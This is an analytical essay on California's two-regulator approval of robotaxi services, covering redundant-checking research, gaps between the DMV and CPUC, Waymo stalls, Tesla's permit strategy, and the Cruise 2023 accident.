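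A later simulation, Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, found that the three problems do different amounts of damage. It modelled a government that keeps hiring guards until the public feels safe. Common-mode error, in the form of guards who secretly work for the attackers, made security worse. Shirking wasted money and aggravated common-mode error. Overcompensation did not make security worse by itself, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode error. These results partly follow from the model's assumptions, including that the ability to supervise guards stays fixed while their number grows.

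### Experiments on shared checking

Laboratory experiments give some idea of how much people relax when someone else is also checking. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which participants did several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system, either alone or with a partner. Participants in pairs who expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined score was no better than one person's.

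A 25% loss would not usually cancel the benefit of a partner. If a person working alone found 60% of failures, two partners who each found 45% would together find about 70%, provided their misses were independent. So the partners probably also tended to overlook the same failures, although a modest gain could have gone undetected. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

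Regulators usually work in sequence. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this arrangement by having participants search images for rare targets, a task modelled on breast cancer screening. In each of the two experiments, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting after the other.

In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked, and neither put in less effort. The pairs found more targets than people working alone and also raised more false alarms, as expected when either inspector can veto. In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw the first inspectors' marks and spent significantly less time searching. They raised fewer false alarms than the first inspectors, and the pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

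Cymek also describes earlier experiments in which the quality of the first check affected the second. In one, people reviewing a document spent less time and missed more errors if a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not if a less reliable person had. The second regulator may therefore give the least scrutiny to a technical regulator with an excellent reputation.

These experiments gave short tasks to individuals, whereas an agency has lawyers, procedures and a reputation to protect. Still, California's process resembles the second experiment more than the first, because the CPUC knows that the DMV has already given its approval.

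### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals offer better evidence from real work, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines and errors are common enough to count. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children on nine wards. A separate reviewer then looked for errors by comparing the observers' notes with the patients' records, without knowing which doses had been double-checked.

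The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these doses, or 1%, got an independent check. Another 92.5% got what the researchers called a "primed" check, in which one nurse gave the second nurse information that could influence the answer, such as the expected dose. The remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none.

Compulsory double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses that did not require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses, a statistically significant difference.

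The contrast suggests that a check works better when the person doing it sees a reason for it. But Westbrook and colleagues did not assign the checks at random, and the nurses who volunteered for them may already have been more careful. The study also included too few independent checks to show much about them. Checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking, a reduction of 29%. If a second regulator reduced false approvals by the same proportion, the rate in the worked example would fall from 10% to about 7%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the two regulators' mistakes.

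Checks can also fail completely. In the simulated emergencies described in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses had the chance to catch 29 errors at the double-check and caught none. In 14 of those cases they discussed the step that was wrong but didn't notice the mistake. A systematic review summarized in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors. Most of the studies it covered had not established whether the checks were independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* points out that a signature can show that a check took place without showing that anyone thought about it, so the records may not help.

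### When a second approval reduces risk

A second approval works as a safety check only if the second body examines the same danger and has a realistic chance of finding what the first body missed. That chance is better if the second body gathers some of its own evidence and reaches a provisional view before reading the first body's reasoning. In a sequential system, it will already know that the first body approved, but it does not need to know why until then.

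Each body also needs to be accountable for the dangers it misses. After an accident, a government could publish what each regulator knew and concluded, much as the 2018 experiments gave participants individual feedback. The harm from a false approval must also be large enough to justify the additional false refusals. In the example of 1,000 applications, it would have to be more than 19 times the harm from wrongly refusing a safe system, before counting the cost of the second review.

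Supporters of divided oversight reasonably reply that the two bodies are meant to ask different questions, so each can catch harms that the other is not looking for. Suppose half of unsafe robotaxi services drive dangerously and the other half have dangerous arrangements for passengers, such as no way to call for help. A body that examines only driving would miss 10% of the first group and all of the second, or 55% of unsafe services overall. If a second body examines only passenger safety and misses 10% of those problems, the overall share missed falls to 10%. That is a far bigger improvement than most double-checks achieve, and it doesn't depend on the two bodies making independent errors.

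The improvement comes from asking the second question, though, and one body could ask both. The case for two bodies depends on whether separate staff would ask it better, or whether separation would protect one body from capture by the industry. Each danger still gets only one check. The regulators miss dangerous driving 10% of the time, as before the second one was added, and they always miss a danger that neither examines.

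## Harms that neither regulator examines

Lawmakers often divide a subject between two regulators by telling each to leave part of it to the other. This saves companies from answering the same question twice, but it may leave some of the subject to neither regulator. It can also stop a regulator from acting on evidence it already has.

### The line between safety and economics

U.S. nuclear power has one of the sharpest divisions between safety and economic regulation. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a utility, sued, arguing that Congress had reserved nuclear safety for federal regulators. In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not refuse a nuclear plant because of the danger from radiation, but may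 refuse one that is unneeded, unreliable or too expensive. The Court upheld California's ban because the state gave an economic reason for it, which was that a plant with nowhere to send spent fuel might have to shut down or run up unpredictable costs. The Court declined to investigate whether this was the state's real motive.

Suppose a state utility commission receives good evidence that a proposed reactor's cooling system is more likely to fail than the federal regulator believes. The commission can refuse the plant because a broken cooling system would mean long shutdowns at customers' expense, but not because a leak would injure people. It can therefore use the evidence only to the extent that a failure would also cost money.

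This also gives a state that fears radiation a reason to present its fear as a worry about costs. *Pacific Gas and Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development*, a law journal article named after the case, objected that the ruling might let states interfere where the federal government has a substantial interest.

In 1962 the CPUC, which now approves robotaxi services, gave PG&E conditional permission to build a reactor at Bodega Head, near the San Andreas Fault. Opponents later asked the commission to reopen the case. It refused, partly because they were late, and wrote that their expert testimony "might better be considered by the AEC", the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors at the time. In *Northern Cal. Assn. v. Public Util. Com* (1964), the California Supreme Court upheld the refusal but said that the CPUC could examine dangers other than radiation,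 including those from an earthquake. The CPUC had already considered one such danger when it approved overhead lines instead of oil-filled underground cables, after experts testified that the cables could start a fire in an earthquake.

Leaving a danger to another regulator creates a gap only if that regulator doesn't examine it. In this case the AEC examined the fault, so deferring to it did no harm. PG&E gave up the site in late 1964 after the AEC's staff judged it unsuitable.

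### San Francisco's challenge

No federal law stops the CPUC from considering the safety of people outside a robotaxi, and the state law under which it licenses these services requires it to promote "carrier and public safety". But the safety goal it set for its self-driving programme in 2020 was to protect passengers, and the Passenger Safety Plan is mostly about them too. A firefighter whose hose a robotaxi drives over is a member of the public but not a passenger. The DMV's standard mentions "exacerbating injury", so it could cover a car that delays an ambulance, but the department had little information about stalled cars at the time.

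San Francisco raised the problem when Waymo first applied to charge for driverless rides. In January 2023 the city asked the CPUC to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in set steps. It also asked the commission to publish performance data before each expansion. According to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), staff concluded the requests were policy objections to settled decisions and so not a proper protest.

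On 7 August, three days before the vote, Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the commission that her staff had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with emergency work. Cars had blocked fire stations, forced fire engines to go around the block, and driven unpredictably into emergency scenes. Some had touched or nearly touched firefighters or their equipment. Waymo said it took 10 minutes on average to resolve the 58 cases in which it had to retrieve a car, and Nicholson pointed out that a fire can double in size in one minute.

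The commission approved the service anyway. The city's transport agency (SFMTA) and two other local bodies then filed *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023), asking it to reconsider. They complained that the commission had imposed no conditions to reduce these incidents and had not even required Waymo to count them. They argued that this breached the commission's legal duty to protect the public, and that the advice-letter procedure was too informal to produce an adequate record of the evidence.

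The city's data had weaknesses. It covered both Waymo and its rival Cruise, and the city had acknowledged in January that most of the blockages it had documented did not involve Waymo. The city did not know whether Waymo's cars drove better or just drove fewer miles. It had also logged almost 600 street incidents of all kinds in a year, but that count depended on people happening to report them. In another 2023 filing, SFMTA said that the reporting rules of the DMV and the CPUC "leave large gaps" in what regulators and the public know. Those gaps made it harder for the city to show why the missing data mattered.

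Refusing the permit would not have taken the cars off the road. Both companies could already give free driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). But a company that loses money on every ride has little reason to run a large fleet. The fare decision therefore probably affected how many robotaxis firefighters would encounter, and the commission set no limit on fleet size.

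In its resolution, the commission acknowledged the "continued and emerging challenges" that the fire department and others had described, but it judged Waymo's application only against the requirements it had set in 2020, which Waymo met. It promised to address the remaining problems in a rulemaking, and said that any new rules would also apply to Waymo and that it could suspend or revoke the permit. In November 2023 the commission amended the resolution but left the approval in force. The CPUC's *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024) also rejected Los Angeles's challenge to the approval of Waymo's expansion there.

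Waymo argued that vehicle safety was the DMV's job and that cities could handle disruption by enforcing traffic law. San Francisco said it lacked the tools to enforce traffic law against these cars. The CPUC was waiting for new rules, the DMV was not collecting the relevant reports, and the city could not act by itself.

### The December 2025 power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to reach him.

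Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they passed through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can safely proceed, and waits for the reply. At about 5 p.m. these requests rose far above their usual level and the replies slowed down. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service.

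Waymo (2026) gave most of these details in its answers to questions from the CPUC. It had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and they made the 1,593 long stops that legislators later cited. Waymo said this total included stops caused by ordinary traffic and other people's driving. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved.

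A car that is unsure about a junction and asks for help is behaving sensibly. Waymo's traffic jams came from hundreds of cars sharing one pool of remote staff, so a regulator that examined only a single car's driving or a single passenger's safety could miss the problem. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. He argued that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a company that manages each car as if it were independent.

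Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests for help. It told the commission that the power cut raised no safety issue requiring new rules.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie complained in a letter that the gridlock had trapped public shuttle buses, KQED reported. Waymo's remedies for traffic lights that go dark during power cuts would not have prevented this jam, which had a different cause.

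### San Diego's trolley tracks

The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS) runs the region's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis. In January 2026 its board voted almost unanimously to oppose adding driverless cars without local regulation or oversight, according to ABC 10 News' *MTS Board comes out against self-driving vehicles*. MTS cited the San Francisco power cut in its protest about blocked trolley tracks, but staff at the California Public Utilities Commission answered that road safety was "within the purview of the DMV".

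This was a fair description of the law, but the DMV had approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego on 21 November 2025, 29 days before the power cut produced this evidence. When the CPUC made its own decision nine months after the DMV's, its staff treated the evidence as a matter for the DMV. The opponents of the Bodega Head reactor, by contrast, could take their testimony to AEC hearings that had not yet happened. MTS could still write to the DMV, which can restrict a permit after granting it, but only after the approval was complete. One way CPUC staff could remedy this is to send such a protest to the DMV and wait for a written answer before approving the service.

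Waymo began public rides in San Diego on 1 September, according to ABC 10 News' *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026). On 17 November, a driverless Waymo got stuck on the trolley tracks at a crossing near the County Center/Little Italy station. With the gates down and the warning lights flashing, it reversed off the tracks through a gate arm, damaging the barrier. There was no report of a train hitting the car. This account comes from The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an entry in a register of robot incidents that relies on press reports.

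MTS had mainly feared that cars would shut down and disrupt its service, whereas this car got itself off the tracks. The incident still shows that MTS had reason to be concerned about its tracks, but not that the danger fell outside every regulator's responsibility, since a car that misjudges a rail crossing is clearly the DMV's responsibility. In their reply, CPUC staff had named the responsible regulator but had not said whether it had considered San Diego's crossings.

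### The dispute over local control

After the incident, San Diego's transport officials renewed their call for local control. The best argument for local control is that local officials see these problems first. Smith calls them "some of the best informed and yet least empowered actors" in the field, and says first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidizing the industry.

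In November 2026, Waymo paused its whole San Francisco service before a storm. Its cars had backed up traffic there during floods the week before. Mayor Lurie announced the pause and thanked Waymo for its decision, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). The decision was Waymo's to make because the mayor has little authority over robotaxis.

In 2020 the CPUC refused to give cities a veto, which it thought would create a patchwork of local rules. A robotaxi that could legally drive in one city but not the next would be much less useful. Local bodies also have interests besides safety. MTS argued in its protest that Waymo would harm the taxi trade. Sean Elo-Rivera, the board member who proposed the January resolution, chairs the agency's taxi committee. *MTS Board Passes Resolution to Push Back on Driverless Vehicle Expansion* (City of San Diego, 2026) describes the position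 as "pro-worker, pro-safety, and pro-democracy". Those are legitimate aims, but a city with a veto could use it to protect taxi drivers from a safe competitor.

Such a veto would hurt some residents. Times of San Diego (2026) reported that the San Diego Seniors Community Foundation called the board's vote "deeply disappointing" and said the growing older population needs more ways to get around. Organizations for blind people supported Waymo's application. Elo-Rivera complained that companies like Waymo face only "a 20-day desk review", but 20 days is only the period for filing protests, and the San Diego review took far longer.

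In 2024, California legislators shelved a bill that would have allowed local regulation of driverless cars. Members of the transportation committee thought the concerns were legitimate but did not want to give local governments control, according to California Insider's *California Bill Allowing Local Regulation of Driverless Cars Is Amended, Then Shelved*. A weaker power, such as letting a fire department or transit agency demand a reasoned answer from a state regulator before an approval takes effect, might address most of the safety concern. The regulator would have to consider the agency's evidence, but the agency could not block the service for other reasons.

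### Do gaps close only after something goes wrong?

Both state regulators have paid some attention to these harms. A judge in the CPUC's rulemaking sent the companies questions about the San Francisco stoppages on 6 January 2026, 17 days after the power cut. CPUC staff also waited for Waymo's answers about disruptions and children travelling alone before approving its expansion. The DMV's new rules let emergency officials order robotaxis out of an area.

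Most of these steps came after problems had arisen, though. Two newspapers reported in January that children were riding alone in Waymos. The Service Employees International Union attached both articles to a complaint against the company on 27 March (SEIU, *Appendix to Complaint*, 2026), and the CPUC's staff asked about children five weeks later.

The gap in reporting took longer to close. In January 2023, San Francisco asked for data on unplanned stops, and the commission adopted new reporting rules in November 2024. The rules cover stops of two minutes or more in which a car needs outside help. Waymo later used the same measure to describe the power cut. The rules came well after the fire department's complaints, but they were in place more than a year before the cars stalled across San Francisco. They did not guarantee public access to the data, since Waymo claims confidentiality for its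 routine reports and disclosed the December figures voluntarily.

The DMV had likewise published a first draft of its revised rules in 2024, well before the power cut. Its authority to clear an area would probably have had a limited effect that evening, because an order to leave goes to the company, and some of its cars were already waiting for instructions from overloaded staff.

Regulators can act before anything goes wrong when a danger clearly falls within their remit. In 2020, the CPUC required plans for preventing harassment in shared driverless rides, before any company in California could charge for a driverless ride. After Waymo's cars entered freeway work zones, the DMV treated this as a driving problem and banned the cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

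Blocked tracks and fire engines were also foreseeable. The California Transit Association warned the CPUC in January 2023 that driverless cars had already blocked light rail vehicles and buses in San Francisco. In September 2026, San Diego's city council asked for more safeguards after robotaxis had impeded first responders (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). The warnings came from people who knew the streets well, but no regulator had to resolve them before approving a service. A regulator has a stronger reason to respond after an incident, because the public can see the consequences of doing nothing.

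Learning from incidents can be a reasonable way to regulate a new service. A regulator that waited until it could foresee every problem would refuse many safe services. The approach depends on early failures being small and recorded, and on the regulator being able to change a permit afterwards. It would work badly if the first serious failure came during a major earthquake, when hundreds of stalled cars could block fire engines and people trying to leave. Smith notes that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended planning for emergencies and evacuations, but the committee no longer exists.

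## How companies choose the easier approval

A company that needs two approvals has a reason to try to need only one. It can relabel its product so that a stricter rule no longer applies, or avoid the act that triggers an approval, such as charging a fare. It can also enter the market on the easier permit alone, or operate in another jurisdiction instead. These are forms of regulatory arbitrage, and many are legal. Tesla has used several of these methods for its ride service.

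### Tesla's limousine permit

In November 2024 Tesla applied to the CPUC for a charter-party carrier permit. The permit lets a company's employees drive passengers on prearranged trips in cars the company owns, according to BusinessGhana's *What Tesla can and can't do in California*. The commission granted the permit on 18 March 2025, initially for carrying Tesla's own staff, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Approved to Offer Passenger Rides in California*.

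A robotaxi service also needs self-driving permits from both agencies. Tesla had only one, a DMV permit for testing with a safety driver, according to CBT News' *Tesla gets first green light for robotaxi plans in California*.

| Permit | What it allows | Did Tesla have it? |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC charter permit | Paid rides with a human driver | Yes, from March 2025 |
| DMV permit to test with a safety driver | Tests of self-driving cars, with no fares | Yes, as of March 2025 |
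| DMV driverless testing and deployment permits | Driverless tests, then public use | No |
| CPUC self-driving pilot and deployment permits | Free rides, then paid rides, in self-driving cars | No |

The charter permit was enough to start a business. Tesla began giving rides in July 2025, and on 24 July it told the CPUC that it would offer them to employees' friends and families and to selected members of the public. It called the cars "robotaxis", although they had human drivers, according to Planetizen's *Tesla Announced Human-Assisted Robotaxi Launch in San Francisco*. The commission responded that Tesla could not carry the public "(paid or unpaid) in an AV with or without a driver", according to ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*. Tesla could carry them only in an ordinary car with a human driver.

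In comments filed with the commission, Tesla (2025) said it had given more than 40,000 rides in California by the end of October. In almost all of them, the driver used Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance software, at some point. Waymo, by comparison, was making over a million trips a month in the state by September, according to the California State Assembly.

On 24 March 2026, a podcast host mentioned taking a paid Tesla "robotaxi" ride in San Francisco. His guest, CPUC deputy executive director Pat Tsen, replied that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" (EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026)). Tsen said Tesla had the same type of permit as a limousine company, and that the person in the driver's seat was the driver, "not a safety driver" (Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is 'not operating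 an autonomous vehicle service'* (2026)). Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla's Bay Area cars still had people in the driver's seat in August.

### How one label removes both approvals

SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies driving automation by level. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. A Level 3 system drives the car in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system needs no driver within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to handle.

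California counts a car as autonomous only at Level 3 or above, and Tesla classifies its software as Level 2. The CPUC explained in its *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules* that a Level 2 car does not need a DMV self-driving permit and cannot get one. The CPUC's own self-driving permits depend on the DMV's permits and use the same definition, so a company whose car falls outside the DMV's programme also avoids the CPUC's.

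Tesla has a good legal case for labeling its software driver assistance. The software needed a human driver, the CPUC agreed with the label, and an Uber driver can use the same software without a special permit. The CPUC had no rules on how commercial drivers should use driver assistance.

Tesla's advertising was harder to reconcile with that label. From May 2021 it marketed its driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also said the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV, which licenses car makers and dealers as well as self-driving cars, filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023.

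After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found Tesla's marketing misleading and proposed suspending its manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV adopted the findings on 16 December but reduced the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of its Full Self-Driving software. In February 2026 it dropped the disputed Autopilot marketing and avoided the suspension, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

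Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the two names for years, one since 2014 and the other since 2016. That is a fair criticism of how slowly the DMV acted, but it doesn't make the names accurate.

The DMV's decision did not change Tesla's exemption from needing a self-driving permit. The department found the advertisements misleading because the cars could not drive themselves, and Tesla was exempt for the same reason. The case concerned cars that Tesla sold, so it did not settle whether Tesla could call a ride with a human driver a "Robotaxi".

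### The dispute over reporting

Companies in the CPUC's self-driving programmes must report trip details, including locations, miles driven and stoppages, but Tesla's charter service is exempt. Waymo asked the commission to require quarterly reports from commercial services that use Level 2 systems, and to stop those services from calling their rides "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Uber also wanted rules on marketing. Both companies compete with Tesla, so they had a commercial interest in these proposals as well as a safety argument.

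Tesla (2025) replied that the reports would give the CPUC "voluminous data of little value" and might discourage companies from using a technology that prevents crashes. It pointed out that the commission could request data on particular trips and that federal rules already required reports of serious crashes. It also argued that the proposal exceeded the commission's authority over autonomous vehicles.

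Tesla (2026) argued that California already had laws against misleading advertising. It supported driver training and advance notice to passengers, and its terms of service told customers that their ride would use a Level 2 system. It opposed requiring drivers to get a passenger's consent before turning the system on, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to decide when to use it.

Tesla is right that a human driver makes its service different from Waymo's. Tesla says it completed all its rides without interruption when the December 2025 power cut stranded Waymo's cars. But the commission can ask about a particular trip only if it knows something went wrong. Existing advertising law also worked slowly. The DMV's decision came more than four and a half years after the advertisements it challenged.

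Tesla's safety figures don't settle the dispute. The company reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with one per 702,000 miles for American driving in general. This compares Teslas on roads where drivers chose to use the system with cars of all ages on all roads. Tesla had also reported only three crashes involving its California ride service by October 2025, and said the software caused none of them. That is encouraging, but 40,000 rides are too few to show how often rare, serious crashes would happen.

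Baker's September 2026 draft did not address Level 2 services and left the proceeding open.

### Rides without fares and cars without passengers

In California, a robotaxi company generally cannot avoid the CPUC by giving free rides. The commission's authority covers carriage for pay, but the pilot programmes also cover free rides.

A company can get approval more easily if it doesn't charge fares. It can carry members of the public in a CPUC pilot with only a testing permit from the DMV, as Waymo and Cruise did in San Francisco before they were allowed to charge.

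A passenger who rides for free faces the same crash risk as one who pays. Requiring a permit only when a company charges fares is useful if the regulator wants to prevent overcharging, or to limit a service's size by making it unprofitable. If the goal is physical safety, it makes more sense to require a permit whenever a company carries the public.

A company can also avoid the commercial regulator by not carrying passengers. When the CPUC opened its rulemaking in August 2025, three manufacturers held DMV deployment permits. Nuro used its driverless vehicles for deliveries, and Mercedes-Benz sold cars with a limited Level 3 system to private buyers. Only Waymo also needed the CPUC's self-driving permit. This is how the division of labour should work, since a vehicle that carries only parcels doesn't need a Passenger Safety Plan.

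The CPUC's existing permits would be difficult to apply to private owners who offer rides in their self-driving cars, because the permits are designed for a single company that makes, owns and runs the fleet. The CPUC wrote that it had no specific rules for ride-hailing companies that dispatch such cars. Tesla wants owners to be able to offer rides if their cars meet both agencies' requirements and operate under the manufacturer's permits. That would bring these cars under the two-approval system, but the agencies would still have to decide who inspects and maintains each car.

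### Moving to another jurisdiction

Tesla started what it calls an autonomous ride service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. By early 2026, it was expanding driverless service there, but its Bay Area cars still needed drivers, according to IT之家's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's application for a Nevada permit. Tesla later added Dallas and Houston, and Nevada approved the permit in August.

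Tesla may have chosen Texas for its light regulation, as Electrek says, but it also has its headquarters and a large factory in Austin. The Deep Dive (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, Tesla had not applied for the permits it would need to carry passengers autonomously in California, so it is unclear whether the state's regulators would have refused.

The DMV took away the driverless testing permit of Pony.ai, a Chinese-American company, after one of its cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The department let the company resume testing with safety drivers in 2022, then suspended it again over problems with those drivers and later reinstated it. According to the California State Assembly, Pony.ai has since moved its operations out of California and now runs its service in China. It may have moved for reasons unrelated to the suspensions.

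When a company leaves a state with stricter rules, it takes its cars with it, so the state at least keeps its own residents safe from them. But the possibility of leaving can also affect the rules for companies that stay, because a regulator worried about local jobs may loosen them before anyone leaves. Tesla warned the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that restricting driver assistance in commercial services could push investment to other markets.

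### Evidence from bank examiners

The best evidence on how much the choice of regulator matters comes from American banking. Comparing the records of strict and lenient regulators is usually misleading, because weak companies may seek out the lenient one. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by studying state-chartered banks that could not choose their examiner. By law, federal and state supervisors took turns examining each bank at fixed intervals.

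Examiners rate a bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). The two examiners took turns applying the same rules to the same bank, and neither the bank nor its condition determined whose turn it was. A consistent difference in their ratings would therefore come from the examiners.

Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, more capital relative to their risks, and lower profits. They probably reported more bad loans because the tougher federal examiners made them acknowledge losses sooner.

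Agarwal and colleagues found that states with more lenient regulators had higher rates of bank failure and lower repayment of government aid. An earlier version of the paper also found that when a state was more lenient towards a particular bank, that bank was more likely to be in severe distress later. These links are less certain than the difference in ratings, because the rotation doesn't rule out other causes. For example, a state with a weak economy might have both forgiving examiners and more bank failures.

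The study attributed the leniency mainly to the weight state regulators gave to local economic conditions, and partly to their smaller resources. It found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. In the 2012 working paper, Agarwal and colleagues had instead reported that industry influence explained some of the differences between states.

Two of the four authors worked at Federal Reserve Banks when they published the working paper, and the Fed is one of the federal supervisors they studied. The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), sent them comments on the paper. The two authors' Fed jobs are a reason for some caution about calling the federal ratings correct and the state ratings lenient. An examiner can also be too strict and make a sound bank cut back on useful lending.

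The study measured differences in how regulators behave, which make switching attractive, but it did not measure switching. Some banks did switch before the 2008 crash. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, turned its national bank into a federal savings bank, which moved its supervision from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Both agencies relied on fees from the institutions they supervised, so each had a financial reason to attract and keep them.

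Countrywide was in serious trouble within months, and Bank of America agreed to buy it in January 2008. Countrywide had made many of its worst loans before the switch, so its new supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, cannot have been the main cause of its collapse. Congress voted to abolish the agency in 2010.

### When a company can't skip either regulator

Suppose a strict regulator passes 10% of unsafe products and a lenient one passes 20%. If companies can choose between them, they go to the lenient regulator, and 20% of unsafe products reach customers. If both must approve and their errors are independent, only 2% do. If the lenient regulator then starts passing 30%, the share rises to 30% where companies can choose, but only to 3% where they need both approvals.

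Requiring approval from both bodies removes most of the reward for finding a lenient regulator. A company has more to gain by changing what a regulator believes it is approving, or by persuading it that no approval is needed. If one in five unsafe products avoided the strict regulator's review because of a favourable label, and the lenient regulator still passed 20%, the share of unsafe products reaching customers would rise from 2% to 5.6%. In this example, deciding correctly which products need approval matters more than keeping the second regulator strict.

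Three of the banking findings probably apply to two-regulator approval. Regulators can apply the same written standard very differently, so a standard such as "unreasonable risk" does not guarantee consistent decisions. A regulator that is also responsible for the local economy may be more lenient, and the same concern applies to any commercial regulator whose job includes promoting an industry. What a company reports may depend on who checks it, which matters when both regulators rely on the company's reports.

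The idea of a race to the bottom applies less well here, because a company can avoid the DMV only with a product that falls outside the DMV's definition, as Tesla did. California could make this less useful by giving the CPUC its own definition of a self-driving service, based on how much of each trip the software drives. The commission could then require data from a service that uses the software on almost every ride, even if a human driver is responsible for the car.

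### The case for lighter routes

A lighter permit can be a sensible stage in testing, as in California's pilots. Starting with lower-risk operations gives regulators evidence before they make a harder decision. Tesla's human drivers, if they stay alert, protect passengers while the company improves its software. Tesla says its system warns inattentive drivers and shuts off for the rest of the trip if they don't respond.

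But each stage of approval should produce evidence for the next. The test miles that California's DMV now requires must be driven under its testing permit. Tesla's charter rides use a Level 2 system outside that programme, so they probably don't count. Tesla may learn a great deal from the rides, but California's regulators learn much less.

Competition between jurisdictions can also show that a rule is excessive. If a state with a simpler process gets equally safe robotaxis sooner, regulators in the stricter state should ask what their extra steps achieve. *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, a commentary from the free-market R Street Institute, criticizes California's slow permitting but calls Waymo's latest approval fairly quick by the state's standards. It cites a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer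 crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin.

That is strong evidence for letting Waymo expand. It is weaker evidence about California's second approval, because the figure combines two Californian cities with two in other states. A useful test would compare crashes, stalled cars and passenger complaints city by city, for companies that operate under both kinds of regime. Waymo already operates under both, and federal crash reports cover every state, but data on stalled cars and complaints would depend on each state requiring companies to report them.

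## Who knows, who acts and who is blamed after an accident

Two regulators still depend on each other after both have approved a service. When something goes wrong, each needs facts that the company holds, and a decision by one can shut down what the other has permitted. California has had two serious tests of this. In 2023 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, gave the state's regulators incomplete accounts of an accident. In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway work zones. Although this was publicly known, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved the company's expansion without discussing it.

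### What Cruise told each regulator

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

The regulators were most concerned about the dragging. Many drivers would have hit someone who fell in front of them, but few would knowingly have driven on with that person under the car.

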